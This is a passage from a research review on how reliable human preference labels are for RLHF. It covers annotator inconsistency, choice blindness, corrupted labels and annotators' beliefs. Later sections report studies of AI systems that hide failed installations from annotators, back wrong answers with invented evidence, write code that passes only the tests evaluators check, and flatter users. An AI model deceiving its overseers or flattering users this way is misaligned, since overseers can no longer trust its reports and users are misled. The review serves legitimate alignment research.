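These cases show that large swings happen, but not how common they are, because the 44 pairs include only answers that changed. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But someone might like "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at first and be tired of it by the third time they read it.

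The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A language model had written versions of each request at 11 levels of harm, and the team chose mostly borderline versions.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown, a difference that is hard to defend. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and on the least technical pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 89% of annotators rated the two prompts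 within 15 points of each other.

The best-known results of the paper use a different measure. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency = variance of the ratings within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the same annotator's ratings.

A ratio of 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators averaged less than 1. The more consistent half, with the lower ratios, rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points.

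Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated small annotation teams by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority labels, but that is about the total for both comparisons. The 17 flips from filtering out the less consistent half are 11% of the prompts. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some verdicts too, since many of the prompts are borderline.

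A more serious problem with the ratio is that it doesn't test whether annotators answer the same question in the same way. The prompts within a theme range from harmless to dangerous by design. An annotator who gives 5 to a question about how a school records grades and 80 to a request for pupils' personal details looks less consistent than one who gives both prompts 70, but only because the first annotator sees a difference between them. So the analysis shows that the choice of annotators can move harm ratings in one direction, but it doesn't show that the more consistent annotators have better-founded views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. In a version of the abstract listed by the ICML conference, they say more cautiously that their framework "raises the question" of whether RLHF treats noise as signal.

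The same dataset contains evidence of real judgment, in two patterns that random answers would not show. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between people's ratings and the language model's target levels of harm. People with more experience of online toxicity also tended to give higher ratings, although the annotators' traits explained only a small part of the variation.

### People who defend choices they did not make

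People often fail to notice when someone secretly replaces what they chose, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, participants chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether the same thing happens with preference labels.

Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI answers from the dataset Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After some of the choices, participants saw a page showing one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and had to explain their choice. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants did not detect 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four.

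One participant had preferred an explanation that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

Wu had AI models sort the 200 justifications by the answer they matched, and checked the results by hand.

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
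| Says that the answer shown was not the one chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Fits the answer the person originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| Fits the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The experiment shows that people often accept a substituted choice and will justify it. Participants had already given their labels before the swap, so the 91% figure doesn't directly show whether those labels were arbitrary. Someone can choose between two hotels for good reasons and still fail to notice, a moment later, that the booking page shows the other one. Of the 111 justifications with identifiable content, 62% matched the original choice, which suggests that many participants did have reasons for it. Testing whether the first choices were arbitrary would require asking people to make them again, which Wu leaves for future work.

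Nine people who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and decided that objecting was not worth the trouble, or they may have worked it out later. People can give sincere but mistaken reasons for their choices, so a fluent justification is weak evidence of whether someone noticed a swap.

With only fifty participants, the study can show that the effect is large but not how it varies between groups of annotators. The swaps were also easy to miss because participants had no stake in the answers and had never seen them before, and because the two answers in a pair could share most of their wording. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. Professional annotators who can see both answers throughout might also notice more than these participants did.

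Low agreement is a more direct sign that labels may misreport preferences. Wu's participants chose the same answer as the dataset's original annotators only 56% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and the two groups erred independently at the same rate, each group would be wrong about a third of the time. But many pairs probably have no single right answer, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste.

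### Replacing people with AI judges

Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI models, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Each model chose which of two answers was better and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The models could still see their own earlier reasoning, so some may have caught the error by rereading it. When Wu had them first give only a label, without reasoning, four models became significantly worse at catching the error. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, accepted it 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six models stayed almost perfect, apparently because they went back to the original answers.

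Social pressure was far more effective at changing the models' choices. Wu reminded the models of their real choice, told them that the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. Among the 13 models that Wu tested cleanly, the median model switched 91% of the time. An AI judge can therefore have an accurate record of its choice and still abandon it when someone disagrees.

### How many wrong labels can a reward model absorb?

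Wu next flipped known shares of the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained reward models on the altered data. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were flipped in a model with 86 million parameters' training data, and when 33% were flipped for a model with two billion. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer barely changed.

The Bradley–Terry formula explains most of this. If annotators prefer A with probability p and a share s of the labels flips at random, A wins a share of the comparisons equal to

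p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s.

If s is below one half, the better answer still wins most of its comparisons, so the ranking stays the same but the gap between the scores shrinks. The table shows the formula's results for two answers whose true scores differ by two points, alongside the accuracy that Wu's smaller model lost.

| Labels flipped | Two-point gap shrinks to | Measured fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
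|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 17.4 |

As the gaps shrank, other patterns had more influence on the scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Developers therefore can't correct for the smaller gaps just by adjusting the scale, as they could if all the gaps had shrunk in proportion.

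The damage also depended on which labels were flipped. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. If annotators are least reliable on close calls, random flips understate the damage from their actual errors.

To see the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answers that the corrupted reward models scored highest, and scored those selections with the uncorrupted reward model. Choosing from more answers helped less as corruption rose, and didn't help at all at 50%, because labels that flip half the time are random. More worryingly, the corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of answers increased, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

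These experiments measure the effect of wrong labels, not how common they are. Wu's 91% comes from secretly swapping annotators' labels, which doesn't happen in ordinary data collection, so it isn't an error rate and shouldn't be compared with the error rates of 16% or 33% that halve the signal.

### Clear differences and averaging

A defender of RLHF can accept that some labels are unstable but argue that annotators are reliable when one answer is clearly better, and that random errors cancel out over many labels. Both points have some support.

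*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of whether people repeat their preferences. Ten people compared AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases they had first called "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (59%). Stronger preferences were expected to last more often, and they did, but the difference could easily be chance in so small a sample. About a quarter of the strong preferences did not last three days, although some of these may have changed only to "about the same".

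Other judgments are steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a long delay with the order reversed. No rating moved by more than one point. Judging similarity is different from stating a preference, but the result shows that paid annotators don't answer every question carelessly.

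The second point, about averaging, depends on the kind of error. The table shows how often the majority is right, assuming one answer is better and annotators vote independently.

| Chance that each annotator picks the better answer | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Adding votes removes random error when annotators are right more often than not. Non-attitudes correspond to the middle row. When mixed with real preferences, they shrink the score gaps without reversing them. The bottom row shows a systematic error, such as when a confident tone leads most annotators to choose the worse answer. More votes then make the wrong result more certain. Constructed preferences can produce this kind of error, because annotators who see the same wording and layout may all respond to the same irrelevant cue.

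Most pairs in an RLHF dataset get only one label, but a reward model in effect averages labels by learning from many similar pairs. More complex statistical models can account for careless annotators or difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist, but argue that a single noise model blurs the difference between an answer that carries no information about values and one that does so only for a particular wording.

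### Does the annotator's state affect the labels?

Working conditions may also cause shared error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material or stressful work may change what annotators prefer. They suggest that annotators under strain may favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical help.

If a share f of the labels comes from annotators in such a state, and the state changes their chance of preferring an answer by δ, then the overall chance changes from p₀ to

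p₀ + fδ.

Suppose annotators are under strain when they give 20% of the labels, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. A comforting answer that would have won 50% of its comparisons now wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would measure the 53% more precisely but wouldn't bring it back to 50%. The shift is small for any one pair, but training could reinforce it if it recurs across thousands of conversations about grief or loneliness.

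There is no direct evidence yet that this happens. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk rely on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, and on research showing that people use their feelings to judge quality. They do not know how often the people who compare AI answers work under similar conditions, or whether strain changes their labels. Models might also sound comforting because their developers wanted them to.

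If the hypothesis is right, an annotator's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content and appear mainly on emotional prompts. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have planned a pilot study that compares three training stages of one open model, but it would only test whether their measures of emotional style work. Testing the proposed cause would require companies' records of what each annotator had seen and when, or an experiment that compares annotators' choices under neutral and stressful conditions.

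## What comes between a real preference and a label?

An annotator can have a firm preference and still give a label that misrepresents it. Tiredness, haste, a mistaken belief or an unexpected reading of the question can change the choice without changing what the person wants. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes the general difficulty, which arises when the goal is to learn someone's mental state, such as a preference or an expert opinion, but the data contain only behaviour.

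Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders it. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they keep only a few small bags in the house. Because those bags empty quickly, the pantry orders large ones. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating more Doritos than they want to. Unlike the egg shopper, who was wrong about a fact, the pantry's owner knows all the facts but lacks self-control.

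The same thing can happen with experts. Software that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, because data on patients' actual conditions are rarely available. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They know of no such software that takes fatigue into account. The training data typically don't include how long the radiologist had been working, so the software learns from diagnoses made by tired radiologists as well as rested ones.

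Kleinberg et al. compare inferring preferences from choices to using sonar. A submarine commander can use an echo's return time only because physics describes how fast sound travels through water. Inferring preferences likewise requires a model of the planner, though the model need not be perfect. Even a pantry programmed to consider just two explanations for the empty Doritos bags would serve its owner better.

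### Hasty choices on Facebook

The best real-world evidence comes from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023), an audit of two Facebook systems. News Feed ranks friends' posts and presumably learns from how people react as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends and presumably learns from whom people choose to add. In a survey of 300 users, people reported putting more thought into adding friends than into reacting to posts. If snap decisions favour people's own group more than careful ones do, News Feed should be more biased than People You May Know.

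In the United States, 662 users shared their screens on a video call while a research assistant recorded the first 60 posts in their News Feed and each poster's apparent race. The users rated how much they wanted to see each post, from 1 to 7. Of these users, 436 also rated how familiar they were with each of their first 60 friend suggestions. The team repeated the audit with 200 users in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims. The table shows how much higher each system ranked people from the user's own group, after adjusting for the user's ratings.

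| Country | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.19 places higher | No detectable difference; the data rule out more than 0.19 places |
| India | 1.11 places higher | About 0.2 places higher, but the data allow anything from zero to 0.84 |

The users themselves rated posts from both groups about equally. For 104 of the American users, the team also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. Friends from their own group had written 45% of the ten posts these users most wanted to see, 51% of the first ten News Feed showed them, and 60% of the ten they had interacted with.

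None of the 50 people the researchers asked guessed that the study was about race, which makes it less likely that users hid a prejudice when rating posts. The comparison between the two systems is weaker evidence because they differ in more than the speed of the choices behind them, and outsiders can't see how either works. Also, one set of ratings measured familiarity with a person, while the other measured wanting to add them as a friend.

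To isolate the effect of haste, the researchers asked people to choose four films from recommendations by named strangers. They randomly paired the films with names that suggested the strangers' race and gender. The rushed group had five minutes, with a clock counting down in milliseconds and a warning that this was not much time. The other group had 15 minutes and a slower clock. The researchers then trained a separate ranking algorithm on each group's choices.

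| Experiment | Own-group advantage in choices (unrushed, rushed) | Own-group advantage in the algorithm's ranking (unrushed, rushed) |
|---|---|---|
| First, 981 people | 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points | About 1 and 2.7 places |
| Second, 753 white men | 0.8 and 0.5 percentage points | 1.9 and 3.3 places |

The first experiment fits the theory. In the second, neither group's choices showed a significant bias, and the rushed group's bias was slightly smaller. Agan and colleagues point out that an algorithm averages many similar choices, which can expose a bias too small to see in the choices. But averaging doesn't explain why the algorithm trained on rushed choices was more biased, since the rushed choices were no more biased than the others.

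The team has since planned two larger experiments with 1,600 white men in each, one with a five-minute limit and the other with a one-minute limit. Each can detect an effect of 2.1 percentage points, according to the trial's registration, also titled *Automating Automaticity* (Agan et al., 2025). The gap in the first experiment was 1.7 points, so either could miss an effect of that size. The registration lists no results.

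As a remedy, Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want to see, learning where their clicks differ from their answers, and using those differences to correct everyone's rankings. Developers could similarly have a few annotators judge a sample of outputs slowly, with time to check facts. This assumes that the slower answers are closer to what people want. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues favour combining behaviour with stated preferences, but warn against relying on statements alone because people often can't explain their intuitive choices.

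### Rewarding results or good decisions

Even a careful annotator may judge something other than what the developer assumes. This matters most when people compare sequences of actions, such as two clips of a robot or two attempts by an AI agent at a long task. The usual assumption is that people prefer the sequence with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards collected within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge the sequence's regret, its shortfall from the best course of action. When actions have predictable results,

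regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end)),

where V is the most reward that anyone could still collect from that point on.

Suppose two people start five steps from a goal and lose 1 point for every step they take. One takes three steps towards the goal and the other takes three steps directly away from it.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 |
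| V(start) | −5 | −5 |
| V(end) | −2 | −8 |
| Regret | −5 − (−3 − 2) = 0 | −5 − (−3 − 8) = 6 |

The two walks have the same partial return, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that annotators will split evenly. If the formula uses regret instead, it predicts that 99.8% will prefer the walk towards the goal, as most readers probably would.

In another example from Knox and colleagues, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, and a second has escaped a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because only the second has lost any points so far, but regret favours the second. The two measures also treat luck differently. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return, but it was still a bad decision, and the version of regret for uncertain outcomes counts it as one.

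Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between paths in a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. Reward functions learned with the regret model also tended to produce better behaviour. But the regret model assumes that annotators can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

Regret also has a theoretical advantage, because unlimited preferences generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function that leads to the same best behaviour as the true one. Preferences generated by partial return don't guarantee this. For example, adding 2 points to the reward for every step changes no comparison between walks of equal length. But the agent now gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, so an agent trained on these rewards would wander for as long as possible and avoid the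 goal. The arbitrary zero point in the scores therefore matters when an agent can decide how long to keep going, although it is harmless when people compare finished answers.

If annotators judge by regret and developers assume partial return, the reward model learns the wrong quantity. In the walking example, it would give 0 points for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away. These numbers, called advantages, measure how much worse each step is than the best available one. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) is about the consequences of this confusion. For example, if someone moved the goal, the true reward would still be −1 point per step, but an agent following the learned scores would keep going to the old location.

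When annotators compare two complete answers to the same prompt, partial return and regret usually rank the answers the same way, because nothing is left to do after either answer. The difference between them matters more for AI agents that carry out long tasks, especially if annotators see only part of the work.

### Teaching annotators to fit the model

Developers can look for a better model of how people judge, or try to make people judge the way their model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the second approach in a 2025 preprint, with a journal version in 2026. Participants learned a delivery game in which, for example, each move subtracted 1 point and reaching the destination added 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. Because the researchers had set the point values, they could check whether an algorithm recovered them from the participants' choices.

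The researchers tried three kinds of intervention, each with a control group. They displayed each path's partial return or regret, taught people to calculate it, or changed the question. For the third, the control question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked other participants which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage judgments of partial return, or which path reflected better decision-making, to encourage judgments of regret.

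| Intervention | People per group | Target | Did choices move towards the target? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the number | 39, with 42 controls | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the number | 43, with 42 controls | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Partial return | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Teach the calculation | 10 | Regret | Yes | Yes |
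| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | 10 | Regret | No | Yes |
| Change the question | 9 | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Change the question | 9 | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Participants in the control groups tended to judge by regret without any instruction, so they may have been intuitively estimating what the trained participants calculated.

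In a further experiment, the game included tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping they would judge each path by where the vehicle ended up, even when that was due to luck. Instead, their choices moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. So a small change in wording can affect what people judge, though not always as the researcher intends.

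Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their interventions change how people express preferences, not the underlying rewards. This is reasonable in their game because the points were fixed and participants knew them. Training participants in ways that help an algorithm recover those points therefore makes their labels more accurate.

Outside the game there are no official points. Someone can honestly prefer winning the lottery to losing it and also think that buying a ticket is foolish. Training this person to report only one of these views discards part of what they care about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both. The risk is greater if people form their preferences while answering, because the training may then give them the preference as well as the way to express it. Displaying numbers to annotators has a similar problem, because a company doesn't know their true rewards.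 The numbers would come from the company's own guess, and annotators who followed them would appear to confirm it.

Closer agreement with a model also doesn't guarantee better results. People who learned to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from their choices. The researchers attribute this to partial return's theoretical weakness.

Annotators may also adjust their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed an AI would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own view to teach it a norm. Such a label records what the annotator wants the AI to learn, which can differ from what they would choose for themselves.

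### What annotators believe about the AI

Annotators who are trying to teach an AI have to guess how well it will act after training, so people with the same values can prefer different actions. For example, annotators who overestimate a self-driving car's ability may prefer a short road along a cliff, and the car may learn to take that road and go over the edge. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a model in which annotators judge each action by how well they expect the trained agent to act afterwards. The regret model assumes that they expect it to act perfectly.

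According to the theory, annotators should ideally have the beliefs that lead to the best agent that training on the given comparisons can produce. In a simple setting with error-free labels, the loss from a mistaken belief is at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where δ is the size of the annotator's error about the value of an action and γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10 points in total, because its effects can continue over many steps.

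The paper also tests the idea with simulated annotators and an agent that crosses a grid with cliffs. The agent sometimes moves at random. The table compares the average score when annotators assume the agent never moves at random to the average score when they know how often it really does.

| Chance of a random move | Annotators assume none | Annotators know the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
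| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Annotators' accurate beliefs about how often an agent moved at random helped the clumsier agents a little but hurt the agent that did so 10% of the time. Excessive pessimism did more harm. When annotators assumed that a flawless agent moved at random half the time, its score fell from 7.92 to 3.47.

In one experiment, one group watched a simulated car drive well and another watched it drift across lanes and crash. Both groups then compared 15 pairs of clips in which a car drove legally, either faster or more cautiously. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants and equalised the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. The analysis included only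 answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels might differ.

The paper recommends showing annotators how the agent currently behaves and keeping them informed as it improves. It considers this manipulation only if the examples are unrepresentative. A company that showed annotators only its car's best drives could get them to favor bolder driving in their labels without changing how much they cared about safety.

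### What annotators can't see

Annotators may also have false beliefs about what the AI has already done. An agent may read web pages or run hundreds of commands, while the annotator sees only a short report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models an annotator who estimates what happened from the visible evidence and chooses the output with the higher expected value.

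One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed installation with a hidden error is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The annotator sees no error and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure. The expected value is

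0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2.

This is better than −5, so the annotator will nearly always prefer the clean log to one with a visible error. They would prefer the visible error only if they believed that more than five in six clean logs hide a failure. If the agent did hide a failure, the annotator has labelled the worse outcome as the better one, even though they care about the right things and reasoned correctly from the evidence.

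Lang and colleagues describe two kinds of behaviour that such labels can encourage. In deceptive inflation, the AI makes people overestimate its work, as when it hides an error. In overjustification, it makes its work worse to stop people from underestimating it, for example by filling the log with unnecessary detail. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the annotator sees, then whenever standard RLHF settles on a suboptimal policy, that policy shows at least one of these behaviours.

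Knowing the annotator's beliefs would help, but it might not be enough. In the example, a developer who knew about the 80% and 20% estimates could work out that the average value of a clean log was −1.2. That average fits the true values, 0 for an untouched computer and −6 for a hidden failure, but it also fits a person who values an untouched computer at −1.5 and doesn't mind hidden failures. Lang and colleagues show that this ambiguity disappears in some situations and is large enough in others to allow arbitrarily bad results. Showing the annotator the full list of commands would resolve the ambiguity here, provided they had time to read the list.

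### Judgments after the consequences

Some of the missing evidence doesn't exist when the annotator answers. For example, a recipe may read well but taste bad. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate an AI conversation straight away and again after a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average.

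| Rating | Went up | Went down |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

People mostly became more critical, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. The follow-up also asked people whether they would now rate the conversation differently, which may have encouraged them to revise their answers.

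The interviews give a better idea of why people changed their minds. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed. This person presumably wanted accurate information all along, and only their knowledge of the answer had changed. Another participant raised their ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers. Most annotators never get the chance to revise their ratings this way, because they don't cook the recipes or send the emails they compare.

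Gebreegziabher and colleagues don't treat the later rating as the correct one. A later rating can bring in new errors as well as new facts. If a storm ruins a sensible holiday plan, a disappointed traveller may rate it poorly even though nobody could have planned better with what was known at the time.

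## What happens to models trained on labels, and when are labels enough?

If annotators prefer a wrong answer slightly more often than a right one, a model trained on their labels can end up giving the wrong answer almost every time. Reinforcement learning keeps making the higher-scoring answer more common, even when it scores higher only because annotators tend to misjudge it.

The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the conditions under which RLHF increases it.

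### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose a user mentions a false belief. Before reinforcement learning, the model corrects the user in 80% of its answers and agrees in the other 20%. Annotators prefer the agreeing answers 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores them 0.41 points higher. In the idealised form of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues studied, training reweights each answer according to its score, r:

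new probability ∝ old probability × e^(kr).

Here k measures how strongly training favors high scores relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Each extra unit of k multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. If annotators preferred the corrections 60% of the time instead, each extra unit would divide the odds by 1.5.

| Strength of training, k | Share of agreeing answers if annotators favour agreement | Share of agreeing answers if annotators favour correction |
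|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

The same process can therefore cause sycophancy or remove it. A model that never agreed with false beliefs before this training would not become sycophantic either way, because there would be no sycophantic answers for training to make more common.

Counting which answers usually win doesn't always predict whether training will favour agreement or correction. Suppose the agreeing answers beat nine out of ten corrections by 55% to 45%, but lose to the tenth by 99% to 1%. The one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the corrections get the higher average score. Strong training can also favour agreement when agreeing answers score lower on average, if a few of them have extremely high scores.

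Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion or objection, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each question. The reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest.

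### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

The classic study is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All of them praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. When users questioned an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2.

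To find out whether labels contributed, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset in terms of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs. Predictions based on these features matched the annotators' choices 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs and being truthful each made an answer more likely to be chosen, other things being equal, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

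Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but did so less reliably on harder misconceptions, where it was more difficult to tell what was true.

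Optimising for such scores had mixed effects. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as reinforcement learning went on. However, some kinds of sycophancy fell when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed. The results are stronger evidence that the labels failed to remove sycophancy than that they created it.

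### Models that became more persuasive but not more accurate

Annotators can also approve wrong answers because the mistakes are hard to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this worse. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, without knowing whether either came from the model before or after RLHF.

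| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

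The share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the story model backed its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try.

A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious problems with the story experiments. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. When the reviewers gave both the language model and the reward model the full text, and switched to a newer language model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer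 model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full text.

Wen and colleagues told the reviewers that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators can't read everything either. The reviewers reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original numbers are therefore poor estimates of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that the effect of training on accuracy depends heavily on whether the judge can check the answers.

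### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers thought the model seemed slightly off before the release, but OpenAI released it after users responded well to it in trials.

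When users give a thumbs-up, they are judging answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes feedback favour agreement more strongly, because users may believe the mistakes in their questions. The researchers have not tested this, but if it is true, users' ratings are riskier than independent annotators' labels.

Two other experiments show how people's immediate ratings can differ from what they would want on reflection. In a study by Hall and Hart, described in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again, while those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and explained their thinking at greater length. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports on an experiment in *Science* with 2,405 people.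 After a single conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were surer that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet they trusted the AI more. A developer who collected only their ratings would have concluded that the sycophantic version was better.

### Sycophancy in 2026

Models are still sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations for and against the user's view in the first response from each of 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024.

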